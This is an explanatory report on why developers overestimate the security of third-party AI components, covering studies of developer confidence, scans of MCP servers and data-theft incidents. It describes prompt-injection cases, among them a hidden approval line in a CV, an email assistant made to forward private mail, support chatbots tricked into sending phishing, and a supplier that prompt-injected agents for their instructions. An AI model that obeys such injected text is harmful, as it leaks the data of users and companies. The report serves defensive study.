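# Why developers overestimate the security of third-party AI components they integrate quickly

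## What does it mean to overestimate the security of a third-party AI component?

A third-party AI component is an AI model, service, agent tool or software package that one party makes and another builds into its own product. A bank might rent a language model to sort its mail, or a shop might put a vendor's chatbot on its website. The integration consists of the code, credentials, permissions and settings that connect the component to the product. Developers often finish it within days because the supplier has already trained the model, set up the machines and written the documentation.

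Developers overestimate a system's security when they believe it resists attack better than it does. The mistaken belief can be about the component (for example, that the model ignores malicious text) or about the integration (for example, that the chatbot can open only the current customer's record). These beliefs go wrong for different reasons, so it matters what the components are and what each connection exposes.

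### Kinds of component

An API, or application programming interface, is the set of calls through which one program uses another. To add a hosted model API, the developer opens an account with a model provider and receives an API key, a long secret string that identifies the paying account. The developer then stores the key on the company's server and writes a few lines of code that send text out and get text back. The model runs on the provider's machines, so any text it processes must be sent there.

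An embedded chatbot or assistant arrives more or less finished, so the developer writes little code. The developer pastes the vendor's script into a web page or switches on an add-on in software the company already has. An administrator approves the chatbot's access to other systems, such as the mailbox or the customer database, and makes most of the security decisions on that approval screen.

Agent tools let a model's output trigger actions in other software. Many now come as MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to AI systems through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes two ways to run one. A local server is a package that runs on the user's machine with that user's rights to files, while a remote server is a web service that anyone on the internet can call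 if it lacks access controls. Both kinds supply a list of their tools with plain-language descriptions, which become part of the model's input. The protocol's main software kits are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but automated builds download the same package repeatedly, so the number of products must be far smaller.

A company that downloads a model or package runs someone else's file on its own machines. One advantage is that customer text can stay on those machines. But the software that loads the model runs with the product's permissions, and the model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, cites a benchmark that covers eight strategies for planting one.

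### A support chatbot built in a week

Suppose a small online retailer wants a chatbot that answers questions about late parcels. On Monday a developer gets a model API key. By Wednesday the chatbot can read customer records, and on Thursday the developer adds a tool that sends email, so customers can get a copy of the answer. On Friday the staff try it, it works, and it goes live.

The chatbot gets access to the records through OAuth, a standard that lets a user or company grant a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The chatbot's software sends the retailer's administrator to an authorization server, which displays the access the software has requested. Once the administrator approves, the server issues an access token. The software attaches the token to every later request, and the system that holds the records checks it. Tokens of this common type work for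 anyone who holds them. Each token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as reading files but not writing them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also uses OAuth, and under its current specification, *Authorization* (2026), a client should request only the scopes it needs.

When a customer types a question, the retailer's code combines it with the developer's standing instructions and the customer's record into a single prompt, then sends the prompt to the provider. The model returns text. If that text contains a request to use the email tool, the retailer's code carries out the request. Ordinary software, not the model, sends the email, and a developer can put a check in that software.

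The email tool puts the retailer's reputation at risk because it sends messages from a genuine company address. The record tool exposes the customer table to any text that steers the model. Anyone who obtains the API key can spend the retailer's money, and the prompts sent over the API connection contain names and orders. To test how far prompts can travel, researchers at the security company Dragos sent roughly two million of them to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each contained unique web addresses and marked credentials that reveal when somebody uses them. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that outsiders opened the addresses and used some of the credentials. Dragos reported evidence of break-ins at providers, and of marketplaces for model access whose suppliers looked at customers' prompts without permission.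 How much of this applies to the retailer depends on which service it bought.

Which of these weaknesses belong to the component, and which to the integration? A rough test is to imagine a more careful team connecting the same component and to ask whether the flaw would still be there. A bug in the provider's own servers would. A token that opens all customer records, where one record would do, would not. The line moves with who wrote what, though. Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, list six recurring developer pitfalls, among them tools that accept any recipient address as free text and servers that leave it to the AI agent to restrain itself. If the retailer's developer wrote the email tool, a free recipient field is an integration flaw. If the tool came from a public directory, the flaw sits in the component, and the retailer's mistake was to connect it without adding a limit. (Cloud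 providers call a division of security duties between supplier and customer "shared responsibility".)

### How such a system fails

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows instructions contained in text it was meant to treat as data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it, and the system approves it, although the candidate never had access to the system.

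The comparison in that title explains why the problem persists. SQL injection is a much older attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because the instructions, the customer's message and the record all become one sequence of tokens (fragments of text), from which the model predicts the next. Training and careful marking of the data lower the odds of a successful injection, but David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will ever eliminate it the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection. A sensible designer therefore assumes that an attacker can use the chatbot's tools directly, and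 considers the worst that could happen.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outwards. The retailer's support chatbot has all three, because it can read customer records, takes messages from strangers and can send email. An attacker could therefore use it to steal those records. When researchers found this combination in products from Microsoft, Google and others, the vendors usually fixed it by blocking the outward communication. The retailer combined the capabilities itself, so it has no vendor to make that fix.

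It is less clear how often attackers do this in practice. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for language-model applications. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent injection, so that fewer clear-cut cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count could also be low because attackers have easier routes, so the ranking is best read as a measure of what practitioners worry about.

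A successful injection can do more damage when a component has excessive permissions. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* distinguishes between tools that can do more than the job requires, accounts that can reach more than it requires, and actions that go ahead without anyone's approval. In its example, a developer gives an assistant that summarises a user's email a plug-in that can also send messages, and a malicious incoming email gets the assistant to forward private mail to the attacker. A read-only plug-in, an OAuth token with a read-only scope, or a rule that the user presses "send" would have prevented this. The retailer's chatbot does have to send email, but only to the address on file for the customer in the chat, and a few lines of ordinary code could enforce that.

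Those few lines depend on knowing who the customer is. Without authentication, the check of who is making a request, an attacker may not need to fool the model at all. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Inti De Ceukelaire, a researcher at the security firm Intigriti, spent a few weekends testing customer-service chatbots and earned over $50,000 in bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws. Some chatbots, almost exactly like the retailer's Thursday feature, would email a transcript on request without properly checking who had asked. With a forged sender address and a simple typed instruction, De Ceukelaire could make a company send a phishing message from its own mailbox.

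A developer overestimates an MCP server's security by assuming that a server that supports the protocol also checks who is calling. The protocol makes authorization optional, and most of the internet-facing servers that Padilla audited had no OAuth. Omitting authorization can be reasonable, because a local server takes its credentials from the machine it runs on, and a server that offers only public weather data may need no login.

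Developers also leak credentials, for example by leaving a key in a public code repository, a log file or the source of a web page, where any visitor can find it. Anyone who obtains the key can do whatever it allows, even if the model is flawless and the permissions are tight. With a model API key, they can at least run up a large bill on the developer's account.

Data can also leak through the supplier, where the customer cannot see it happen. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens belonging to Salesloft Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, to copy records from its clients' Salesforce databases. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the campaign from 8 August to at least 18 August and does not attribute it to a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The attacker searched the stolen records for passwords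 and cloud keys that might give access to other systems, and used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. In Google's account, the attacker used the stolen tokens and did not trick a language model, so a client could not have discovered the problem by testing its chatbot's answers.

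A supplier can also send unwanted instructions itself, without any break-in. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud said in December 2026 that it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions, which it had done as part of its measures against abuse. A developer who thinks of injection as something strangers type into a chat window would not have checked the supplier.

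### A safe model and a secure product

Model providers publish a good deal about safety, by which they often mean whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as for help with a weapon. Jailbreaking means getting a model to drop those refusals. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complains that many people now also use the term for jailbreaking. He says developers who confuse the two often dismiss prompt injection as irrelevant to them, because they think a model that says something dreadful embarrasses its vendor rather than them.

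The support chatbot shows why this is a mistake. A model with an excellent record of refusals has no obvious reason to refuse "Email this order history to the following address." The request is polite and looks harmless. Whether it is legitimate depends on who made it and whose order history it is, and those facts are in the retailer's systems. Conversely, a model that often fails to refuse harmful requests but has no access to data or tools might produce objectionable text, but it has no customer records to leak.

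A model's training is some evidence about the product's security, because providers train models to give the developer's instructions priority over instructions found in the data, which makes prompt injection harder. But it is weak evidence about the recipient field and no evidence about the token in a supplier's database.

### Overestimation, ignorance and accepted risk

If a tester gets the retailer's chatbot to email a stranger after it goes live, the chatbot has a flaw, but that doesn't mean anyone overestimated its security.

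If the developer believed that the chatbot could email only the customer in the chat, they overestimated its security. An overestimate can in principle be measured. If the team thinks the chatbot would withstand a certain attack 99 times in 100, and in a test it withstands 80 attempts out of 100, the gap is 19 percentage points. If the developer never considered who might receive the emails, this is ignorance rather than overestimation, because they had no belief that could be wrong. If the team knew that a stranger could receive an email, judged the harm small for a shop that sells lampshades, and shipped the chatbot, they accepted the risk. A security officer may dislike that decision, but it rests on an accurate belief.

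All of these can occur with a single flaw, such as prompt injection. David C writes that even experienced web developers do not understand it well. He has noticed in conversation that many security professionals know of it but assume that it works like SQL injection, which would lead them to expect a complete fix. He argues that the people who own the risk have to manage what remains, since no product will remove it. He gives no count to support his impression of security professionals, but it shows why the remedy depends on what people get wrong or don't know. Training helps people who have never heard of the attack, but it may do little for an expert who has the wrong analogy.

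Distinguishing overestimation from accepted risk and ignorance requires evidence from before the test. The evidence for overestimation is a recorded belief, such as a survey answer, a design document or a reply to a customer's security questionnaire, that the test result then contradicts. Accepted risk should leave a dated note that describes the flaw correctly and names whoever approved it. A claim made after a breach that the developers already knew about the flaw is weak evidence. Ignorance is the hardest to establish, because asking about a belief can create one. A developer who has never thought about the chatbot's security will still circle a number if a questionnaire offers a scale from one to five, so an open question, such as what could go wrong with the chatbot, ought to come first.

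Overestimating security can overlap with ignorance of a risk or acceptance of it. A developer who has never heard of prompt injection may still feel sure that the chatbot as a whole is secure, and is then both ignorant of the attack and overconfident about the system. A team may sign off on "some risk of injection" while picturing a rude reply, when an attack could expose the customer table. That team has overestimated the system's security, even though it formally accepted the risk.

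A developer can overestimate a system's security even when everything they believe about its filter is true. Willison distrusts filtering products that advertise that they catch 95% of attacks. Suppose the figure is accurate and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through. An attacker who tries twenty times then has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once, so a developer who reads "95%" as "nearly safe" has overestimated the system. The exact number means little because real attempts are not independent. Repeating a failed attempt may achieve nothing, while a patient attacker learns from each failure.

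The belief in question is about how secure the component is, not whether anyone will attack it. The lampshade shop may be right that nobody will bother, and years without an incident can support that forecast even if the chatbot is still as weak as it was on the Friday it went live. Tests can prove that a component has a hole, but finding none doesn't prove it is secure, because the tests may have covered the wrong places. Scans like Padilla's can show that a server has no login, but not whether its developer thought it had one, left it open on purpose, or never asked.

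## Do developers really believe their work is safer than it is?

Few researchers have both asked developers how secure their work is and tested that same work. Most of those who have were studying AI coding assistants, tools such as GitHub Copilot that write or complete code. These experiments are only indirect evidence about third-party AI components, because an assistant helps to write a product, whereas the retailer's chatbot is part of one. They are still relevant because some participants wrote the sort of code that connects a component to a company's data.

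### Two early experiments

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, two thirds of them undergraduates, short programming problems in which it was easy to make security mistakes. They randomly assigned 33 people to use an assistant built on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and 14 to work without it. Everyone could search the web.

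The group with the assistant gave insecure answers more often on four of the five problems the researchers analysed. When asked to write code that adds a student to a database, 36% of those with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it. On an encryption problem, 21% of those with the assistant produced a secure solution, compared with 43% of those without it.

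The participants also rated how secure they thought each answer was. On every problem, the group with the assistant gave higher ratings on average, even though that group's answers were mostly worse. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. The 2.0 is unreliable because it comes from only three people, about a fifth of the 14 who worked without the assistant.

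At about the same time, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) ran a longer experiment, reported in *Lost at C*. They gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which small mistakes in managing memory often create security holes. Students with a Codex assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without it. In the assisted group, 63% of the bugs were in code the students had written themselves.

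This result casts doubt on Perry's finding that AI makes code less secure, but it has no bearing on confidence, because the closing questionnaire covered only the students' backgrounds. The two studies' findings on code security also differ less than they seem to, since Perry and colleagues found no large difference on their one problem in C. Looking back, Sandoval (2026) points out in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* that people write so many bugs in C, with or without help, that a difference between the groups can disappear, and that a web task might have given the opposite result.

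### Forty-four professionals, with and without Copilot

The best evidence on what developers believe comes from Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. They hired 44 professional developers through a freelancing website and gave each of them two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without any AI. They varied which task came with Copilot and which came first, so 22 people did each task in each condition. The researchers told the developers beforehand that their code would be judged on security as well as on whether it worked.

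For the encryption task, participants had to write a function that opens an encrypted connection to a server. For the OAuth task, they had to finish a desktop program that counts the unread messages in a user's Gmail account, with the user's consent. The OAuth task is close to what the retailer's developer does when connecting a chatbot to customer records.

Copilot helped people get their code working. Everyone finished the encryption task, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. On the harder OAuth task, 20 of the 22 people with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. Those who succeeded took an average of 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without it.

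Two security researchers then checked the code by hand against a list of known mistakes and judged none of the solutions fully secure. On the encryption task, the mistakes mostly concerned the version of the encryption protocol and certificate validation, which checks that the program has connected to the intended server and not to an impostor. The program has to confirm that a trusted authority issued the server's certificate and that the name on the certificate matches the server. Three people switched off the first check, so their programs would accept any certificate, and nobody included the second. Leaving it out may be an example of an API blindspot, where a developer misunderstands an API call and can introduce a vulnerability without noticing. Of the 44, 37 chose an outdated version of the protocol or did not specify one.

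In the OAuth programs, participants left the application's secret in the code or in an unencrypted file. They also omitted a value that ties Google's reply to the request the user started. Another safeguard they left out was PKCE, which proves that the program collecting an access token is the one that asked for it. Copilot made no significant difference to any of these mistakes, although it fixed many of the encryption mistakes when the researchers later asked it to review the code.

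After each task the participants said how far they agreed with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". Converted from percentages into people, their answers were:

| Task and condition | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, without Copilot | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| Encryption, with Copilot | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| OAuth, without Copilot | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| OAuth, with Copilot | 17 | 3 | 2 |

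### How large is the belief gap?

The belief gap is the share of developers who think their code is secure minus the share whose code is secure. On the encryption task, 31 of the 44 developers (70%) agreed that they had solved it securely, but none of the 44 had, so the gap was 70 percentage points. It was 77 points among developers working without Copilot and 64 points among those using it.

On the OAuth task, 31 people also agreed, but the calculation is less reliable here because the reviewers checked only programs that ran or needed minor fixes to run, and more than half of the people without Copilot had not produced a fully working program. Unfinished work may also explain why more people in that group called their solution insecure (5, against 2 with Copilot). A developer whose program doesn't run has a reason not to call their solution secure, whatever they know about OAuth.

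Across the two tasks, 31 of the 44 answers in each condition were "agree" or "strongly agree". Of the other 13 answers, 8 disagreed and 5 were neutral without Copilot, while 3 disagreed and 10 were neutral with it.

Without Copilot, 36 of 44 people (82%) failed to recognise their code as insecure, compared with 41 of 44 (93%) with it. This 11-point difference does not show that AI increased overconfidence, because it comes entirely from people who had declined to say that their code was secure.

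In *Aware but Unprepared*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 61 students in a security class how much they trusted the security of AI-written code, and why. Of the 19 who gave the neutral answer, 16 had no clear opinion because they had either not paid attention to security or had no experience of it. If Mousavi's participants were similar, their neutral answers are closer to ignorance than to overestimation. Ignorance may also be less dangerous, since someone who knows they can't tell whether code is secure might ask a colleague to check it.

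Mousavi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of Copilot on these self-ratings, but with 44 answers in each condition, they could easily have missed a true difference of ten or fifteen points in either direction. Most of the developers were confident in insecure code even without AI, so overconfidence may be common among people who write security code rather than caused by AI. Perry's result suggests that AI does contribute, but it comes mainly from students, and its most striking part depends on three people.

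AI could do harm without making anyone more confident, though, because a flawed program can leak users' email only if it runs, and AI can help developers get it running. On the OAuth task, Copilot doubled the number of working programs from 10 to 20, and none of those was fully secure.

### A strict standard and an old model

The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as secure. Mousavi and colleagues counted a solution as fully secure only if it contained none of the mistakes on their list. If the only mistake that counted on the encryption task were the crudest one, accepting any certificate, 41 of the 44 solutions (93%) would pass. Only 70% of the developers believed their solutions were secure, so they would look underconfident by 23 points.

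That standard is too lax. The missing name check is a serious hole, because a program without it will accept a genuine certificate that an attacker obtained for some other site. Other items on the list are more debatable. A program that asks for encryption without naming a version may well get a modern one, depending on how Java is set up, and a desktop program can't really hide a secret from the person who runs it. The statement that participants rated also didn't define "securely", so some of them may have meant "well enough for a two-hour job". The 70-point gap is best read as an upper estimate for these developers, but some gap would remain under any reasonable standard, because nobody checked the name.

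The study also used a dated version of Copilot, which ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model far weaker than the models of late 2026. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026) gives some idea of how models have changed. On a range of Java security tasks, with no special instructions about security, 36.6% of the valid programs that GPT-5.5 wrote contained a detected mistake, compared with 58.5% for Llama-3.3-70B, an older model that anyone can download. No developers took part, so these results don't show whether developers' beliefs about security have changed.

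Better models could narrow the gap between developers' confidence and the safety of their code without making developers better at judging that code. If 63% of programs had no mistakes and 70% of developers were confident, the gap would be about 7 points. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different tasks and different methods of finding mistakes. An average can also hide where the mistakes are. Every valid program that Llama wrote for checking a server's name contained a mistake, but none of its programs for digital signatures did. A developer who had seen only the signature code would have good reason to trust the model, but would be badly wrong to trust its code for checking a server's name.

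Better models may not lead to more secure software in practice, because developers also hand more of the work to them. *SWE-chat* (2026) examined real sessions with coding agents, which are assistants that write and change whole programs. In 41% of cases, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer saved to the project. An automatic scanner found that vibe-coded changes, those left almost entirely to the agent, introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes people wrote alone. Developers chose which work to hand over, so the agents may have received different kinds of task. The figures also don't measure how secure anyone believed the code was.

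### Distrust that doesn't lead to checking

Overconfidence does not seem to be the whole problem, because developers who distrust AI code can still hand in insecure work. Park and colleagues studied 61 students, most of whom had already completed a security course, and 31 of them said they distrusted the security of AI code. The researchers then gave all the students an encryption exercise that did not mention security, along with an assistant secretly trained to suggest insecure code. Of the 31 sceptics, 28 handed in the insecure code, as did all 30 of the other students. On a second exercise, only one of the 61 students avoided doing so.

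The three students who avoided the trap in the first exercise were all sceptics, and Park and colleagues take this as a sign that distrust is a useful first step. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. Even if distrust made no difference, all three would come from the sceptical half about one time in eight. Perry's experiment adds a little support. On a problem about restricting access to files, people with secure solutions rated their trust in the assistant at 1.3 on average, compared with 3.9 for those with insecure solutions, but the secure group had only about three people.

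The researchers had rigged the assistant, so the failure rate is weak evidence of ordinary risk. It is better evidence of whether people look for security problems when nobody reminds them to. It also doesn't prove that the sceptics overestimated how secure their programs were. Park's survey concerned AI code in general, and the students answered it before the exercise. A student who distrusted AI code might still have felt sure about this particular program, which would be overestimation, or might have doubted it and handed it in anyway because it was only coursework.

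*Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* documents this mistaken belief directly. In its experiment, 76 freelance developers worked on password storage, most of them with an AI assistant manipulated to suggest MD5, an obsolete method. Of those told that the AI's recommendations were insecure, 32% still accepted the weak code, mistakenly believing it was secure.

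Professionals show a similar split between what they say and what they do. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them program with an assistant running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most rated their trust in AI code between 4 and 7 out of 10. Yet none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had just discussed it in the interview. Another passage in the paper gives the number who didn't mention it as 12.

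Only two of them caught problems the task had not mentioned. One noticed that the code for updating a user's profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained and learned of a weakness he had not considered. The remaining 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. One engineer said he would not have been satisfied with the same result in his actual job, so a short session with nothing at stake may make developers look more careless than they are.

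Bappy and colleagues argue that AI moves security thinking from writing code to reviewing it, which would be fine if developers did the review. Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 software professionals for *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*. The interviewees said that people generally mistrust AI suggestions and check them much as they would a colleague's code, but also use them widely for security-critical work. A later survey suggests that these checks often aren't for security. In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked about editors that propose the next change to a file and let the developer accept it with one key. Of 269 respondents, 81.1% had noticed insecure suggestions, but only 12.3% said they explicitly checked for security. More than half prioritized whether the code worked.

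Many developers seem to have a roughly accurate opinion of AI code in general but not to apply it to the code in front of them, so lack of knowledge is probably not the main obstacle. In another password-storage study, *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) found that developers with AI assistants put convenience first, but that explicit instructions about security could steer them to secure results. "Overconfidence" may be too strong a word in such cases, because while some of these developers had formed a false belief about their code, others had probably not considered whether it was secure.

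### What about AI features inside products?

No published study appears to have recorded how secure developers thought an AI component was just after they built it into a product, and then tested that belief by attacking the component. This is the main gap in the evidence, and the closest substitutes each lack part of this comparison.

A survey of 202 IT and security leaders comes closest to measuring this belief. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), 94% were confident that their AI agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had taken steps to enforce that limit. The 61-point difference doesn't directly measure overconfidence, because it compares a belief with a reported practice. Nobody tested the agents, and some companies that enforced nothing may still have granted narrow access. The respondents were also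 managers rather than developers, and Cequence, a security company, commissioned the survey.

*Beyond the Protocol* (2025) includes interviews with people who use MCP servers. Even participants with experience in security or software development had limited awareness of how an attack could arrive through a server's configuration or tool descriptions. This finding shows ignorance of the risk, and it concerns users more than the developers who put such servers into products. It fits David C's impression that many security professionals misunderstand prompt injection, but neither source compares people's recorded beliefs about security with test results.

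The coding experiments apply most directly to the code that integrates an AI component. A developer who connects a chatbot to a mailbox has to write or approve OAuth code much like that in Mousavi's second task, which 31 of 44 professionals believed they had solved securely. There is no obvious reason why the same developers would judge their code more accurately when it connects to a language model. If the chatbot is an add-on that an administrator switches on, however, there may be no code to judge, and the belief that it is secure has to come from something else, such as the vendor's description.

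The experiments provide much less evidence about what developers believe about the model itself. Two reviewers can read a Java function and agree on what is missing, but nobody can tell from reading a model which malicious messages it will follow. The gap between believed and actual security could therefore be larger for AI components, since developers have less to correct them, or smaller, if publicity about prompt injection has made them wary. It's hard to say which without a direct study.

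None of these experiments isolated the effect of haste. Mousavi's timings come closest, but they show no consistent pattern. On the encryption task, the people with Copilot finished in about half the time and were, if anything, a little less sure their code was secure. On the OAuth task, they finished in well under half the time and were a little more sure.

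## How secure are quickly integrated AI components when someone tests them?

MCP servers are the easiest AI components to test in large numbers, because many are reachable from the internet and all of them respond to the same opening message. Scans measure the servers' security but not how secure their developers thought they were.

### Four scans in July 2026

Padilla, an independent security researcher, scanned the internet for MCP servers four times in July 2026. A program collected candidate addresses from eleven sources, including package registries, MCP server directories and public logs of new web certificates. It sent each address the message that opens an MCP session and kept the addresses that gave a valid reply. The last run started from about 4,110 candidates. Over the four runs, Padilla confirmed 640 different servers.

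A second program tested 414 of these. It read each server's list of tools, then called them with harmless versions of known attacks. To look for SQL injection, for example, it sent a search tool text that would match every row in the database if the server ran it as a command, then checked whether the reply grew much longer. Padilla reviewed the stronger results by hand and, for the serious ones, built a working attack before contacting the maintainers.

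The tests revealed 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. If each belonged to a different server, about one server in six had one. A document-search server was open to SQL injection. Another server pasted users' text into the model's standing instructions, so a user could override them by typing a few lines. A third had a tool that would fetch any web address, including the internal address where a machine in Amazon's cloud gets its credentials. The evidence for this last flaw is weaker because Padilla inferred it from a delay of 11.9 seconds, when the usual reply took 0.3 seconds. The delay suggests that the server tried the address, but not that it would have returned the credentials.

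*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher rate, based on analysing code instead of attacking servers. Automatic analysers found at least one recognised weakness in 191 of 222 public MCP server repositories (86%). These tools flag code that resembles a known mistake, whether or not an attacker could reach it, so the 86% is closer to the share of servers that need further checking than to the share that could be exploited.

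### Is a server without OAuth insecure?

Padilla found that 380 of the 414 tested servers (91.8%) had no OAuth, but this is a poor measure of insecurity because some of those servers required an API key or a fixed token instead. Some of the tokens, however, were predictable or empty. In the 21 July run, 106 of the 464 confirmed servers (23%) offered tools to callers without any credential.

The method also inflates the 91.8%. A server that requires OAuth normally rejects callers without a token, and Padilla excluded servers that refused the first contact. The group of 414 is therefore missing many servers with OAuth.

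In a larger study from May 2026, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find 7,973 live servers, then sorted them by the kind of login they required.

| | May 2026 study | July 2026 scans |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 5,545 of 7,973 (69.5%) | 380 of 414 (91.8%) |
| No credential of any kind | 3,233 of 7,973 (40.5%) | 106 of 464 (22.8%) |

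The studies disagree on both figures, and in opposite directions, probably because they searched different places and recorded logins differently. Together, they suggest that between a quarter and two fifths of the MCP servers a scanner can find give anyone access.

Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations that did not appear to hold sensitive data. One, however, was connected to a company's customer records, and any caller could read more than 5,000 of them, with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The company had meant the server for internal use and had left out the login by mistake. This is a rare case where a scan gives some idea of what the owner intended. The researchers don't say how many servers they looked at, so we can't tell how common such mistakes are.

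Servers that let strangers run commands on them are less likely to be harmless demonstrations, since there are few obvious good reasons to allow this. Padilla counted 687 tools that run such commands without requiring a login. The count relies largely on the tools' names and descriptions, and one server can offer several of them. Some may also run in an isolated environment where they can do little damage.

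### Servers that do have a login

A login that doesn't work is better evidence of overestimated security than a missing login, because adding a login shows that someone wanted to keep strangers out. The evidence is still indirect, since the developer may have known about the flaw and left it.

Zhou and colleagues tested the logins of 119 MCP servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, was in how AI programs register. An MCP server often lets new programs register themselves, because many different programs may connect to it. The program gives an address to which the server should send an authorization code, which the program then exchanges for an access token. The 114 servers let anyone register any address. An attacker could register their own address, send a victim a link to the server's real approval page, and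 collect the code when the victim clicked "approve". On 72 servers, the approval page didn't show where the code would go.

81 servers also let a program skip the safeguard PKCE or use a weak form of it. Mousavi's participants left PKCE out of their Gmail programs, so at least one mistake from the coding experiments is common in deployed AI components too.

All 119 servers tested had a flaw, but they were only about 5% of the servers with OAuth. The researchers could test only servers that allowed self-registration, the feature behind the most common flaw, and strict company access controls kept them out of another 316. The sample therefore probably leaves out the better-defended servers. Flawed OAuth is also common outside AI. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier test in which 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. The registration attack also works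 only if a victim approves the request. Still, the team obtained nine entries for the flaws in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

### Did haste cause the flaws?

Padilla infers, mainly from how short-lived the servers were, that developers ship MCP integrations "at the pace of a weekend project", without a security review. Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer responded on 24 July.

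This inference is weak because a short life doesn't show that a server was built quickly, let alone that anyone put it into a product. Automated tests create servers and delete them minutes later, and a server on a developer's laptop goes offline when the laptop sleeps. Padilla mentions both possibilities. Differences in how well each scan worked may also explain some of the change. In the three days before 21 July, confirmed servers rose from 140 to 464, while candidates grew by only 13%. The true number of servers is unlikely to have tripled in that time.

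The most dangerous servers also tended to last longer than the others. Of the 41 that Padilla rated critical, 9 (22%) had disappeared three days later, compared with 184 of the other 423 (43%). Padilla suggests that people were using the dangerous ones for real work. If that's right, the critical servers were the least like weekend experiments, so the short lives of many servers don't show that the worst ones were unimportant.

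Padilla offers a better explanation elsewhere in the paper. The usual way of creating an MCP server doesn't include a login, so the developer has to add one. Someone who spent a month on a server but followed the same instructions would also end up with one that has no login.

Zhou and colleagues point instead to how quickly the protocol changed. The first version, in November 2024, did not require remote servers to have a login, and three revisions in 2025 added and then reworked the rules for OAuth. Many developers seem to have built just enough of OAuth for AI programs to connect and left out the checks that make it secure, which would be a kind of haste. But neither study recorded how long developers spent on a server, so neither shows whether those who took more time made fewer mistakes.

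### A contact chatbot that could read support cases

Scans like these miss most of the AI components inside companies' products, such as the retailer's support chatbot. The best evidence about those components comes from what companies and researchers publish after something goes wrong. These reports are a skewed sample, because a company usually has to tell its customers when someone steals their data but can quietly fix a flaw that nobody has exploited, and thefts that nobody notices go unreported. The reports can show how a failure happened, but not how often such failures happen.

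Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was one of hundreds of organisations that lost data through Salesloft Drift in August 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025). It used Drift's chatbot to let website visitors contact it. Drift held a credential for Cloudflare's Salesforce system, where staff keep customers' support cases.

According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker first got into the supplier Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where companies store code, between March and June 2025. From there, the attacker moved to Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens that connected Drift to its clients' software.

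On 12 August the attacker used one of these credentials to log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system. Over the next few days they counted the records, studied how the support team handled cases and looked up the limits on large exports. On 17 August they copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job to hide what they had done. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the theft on 23 August.

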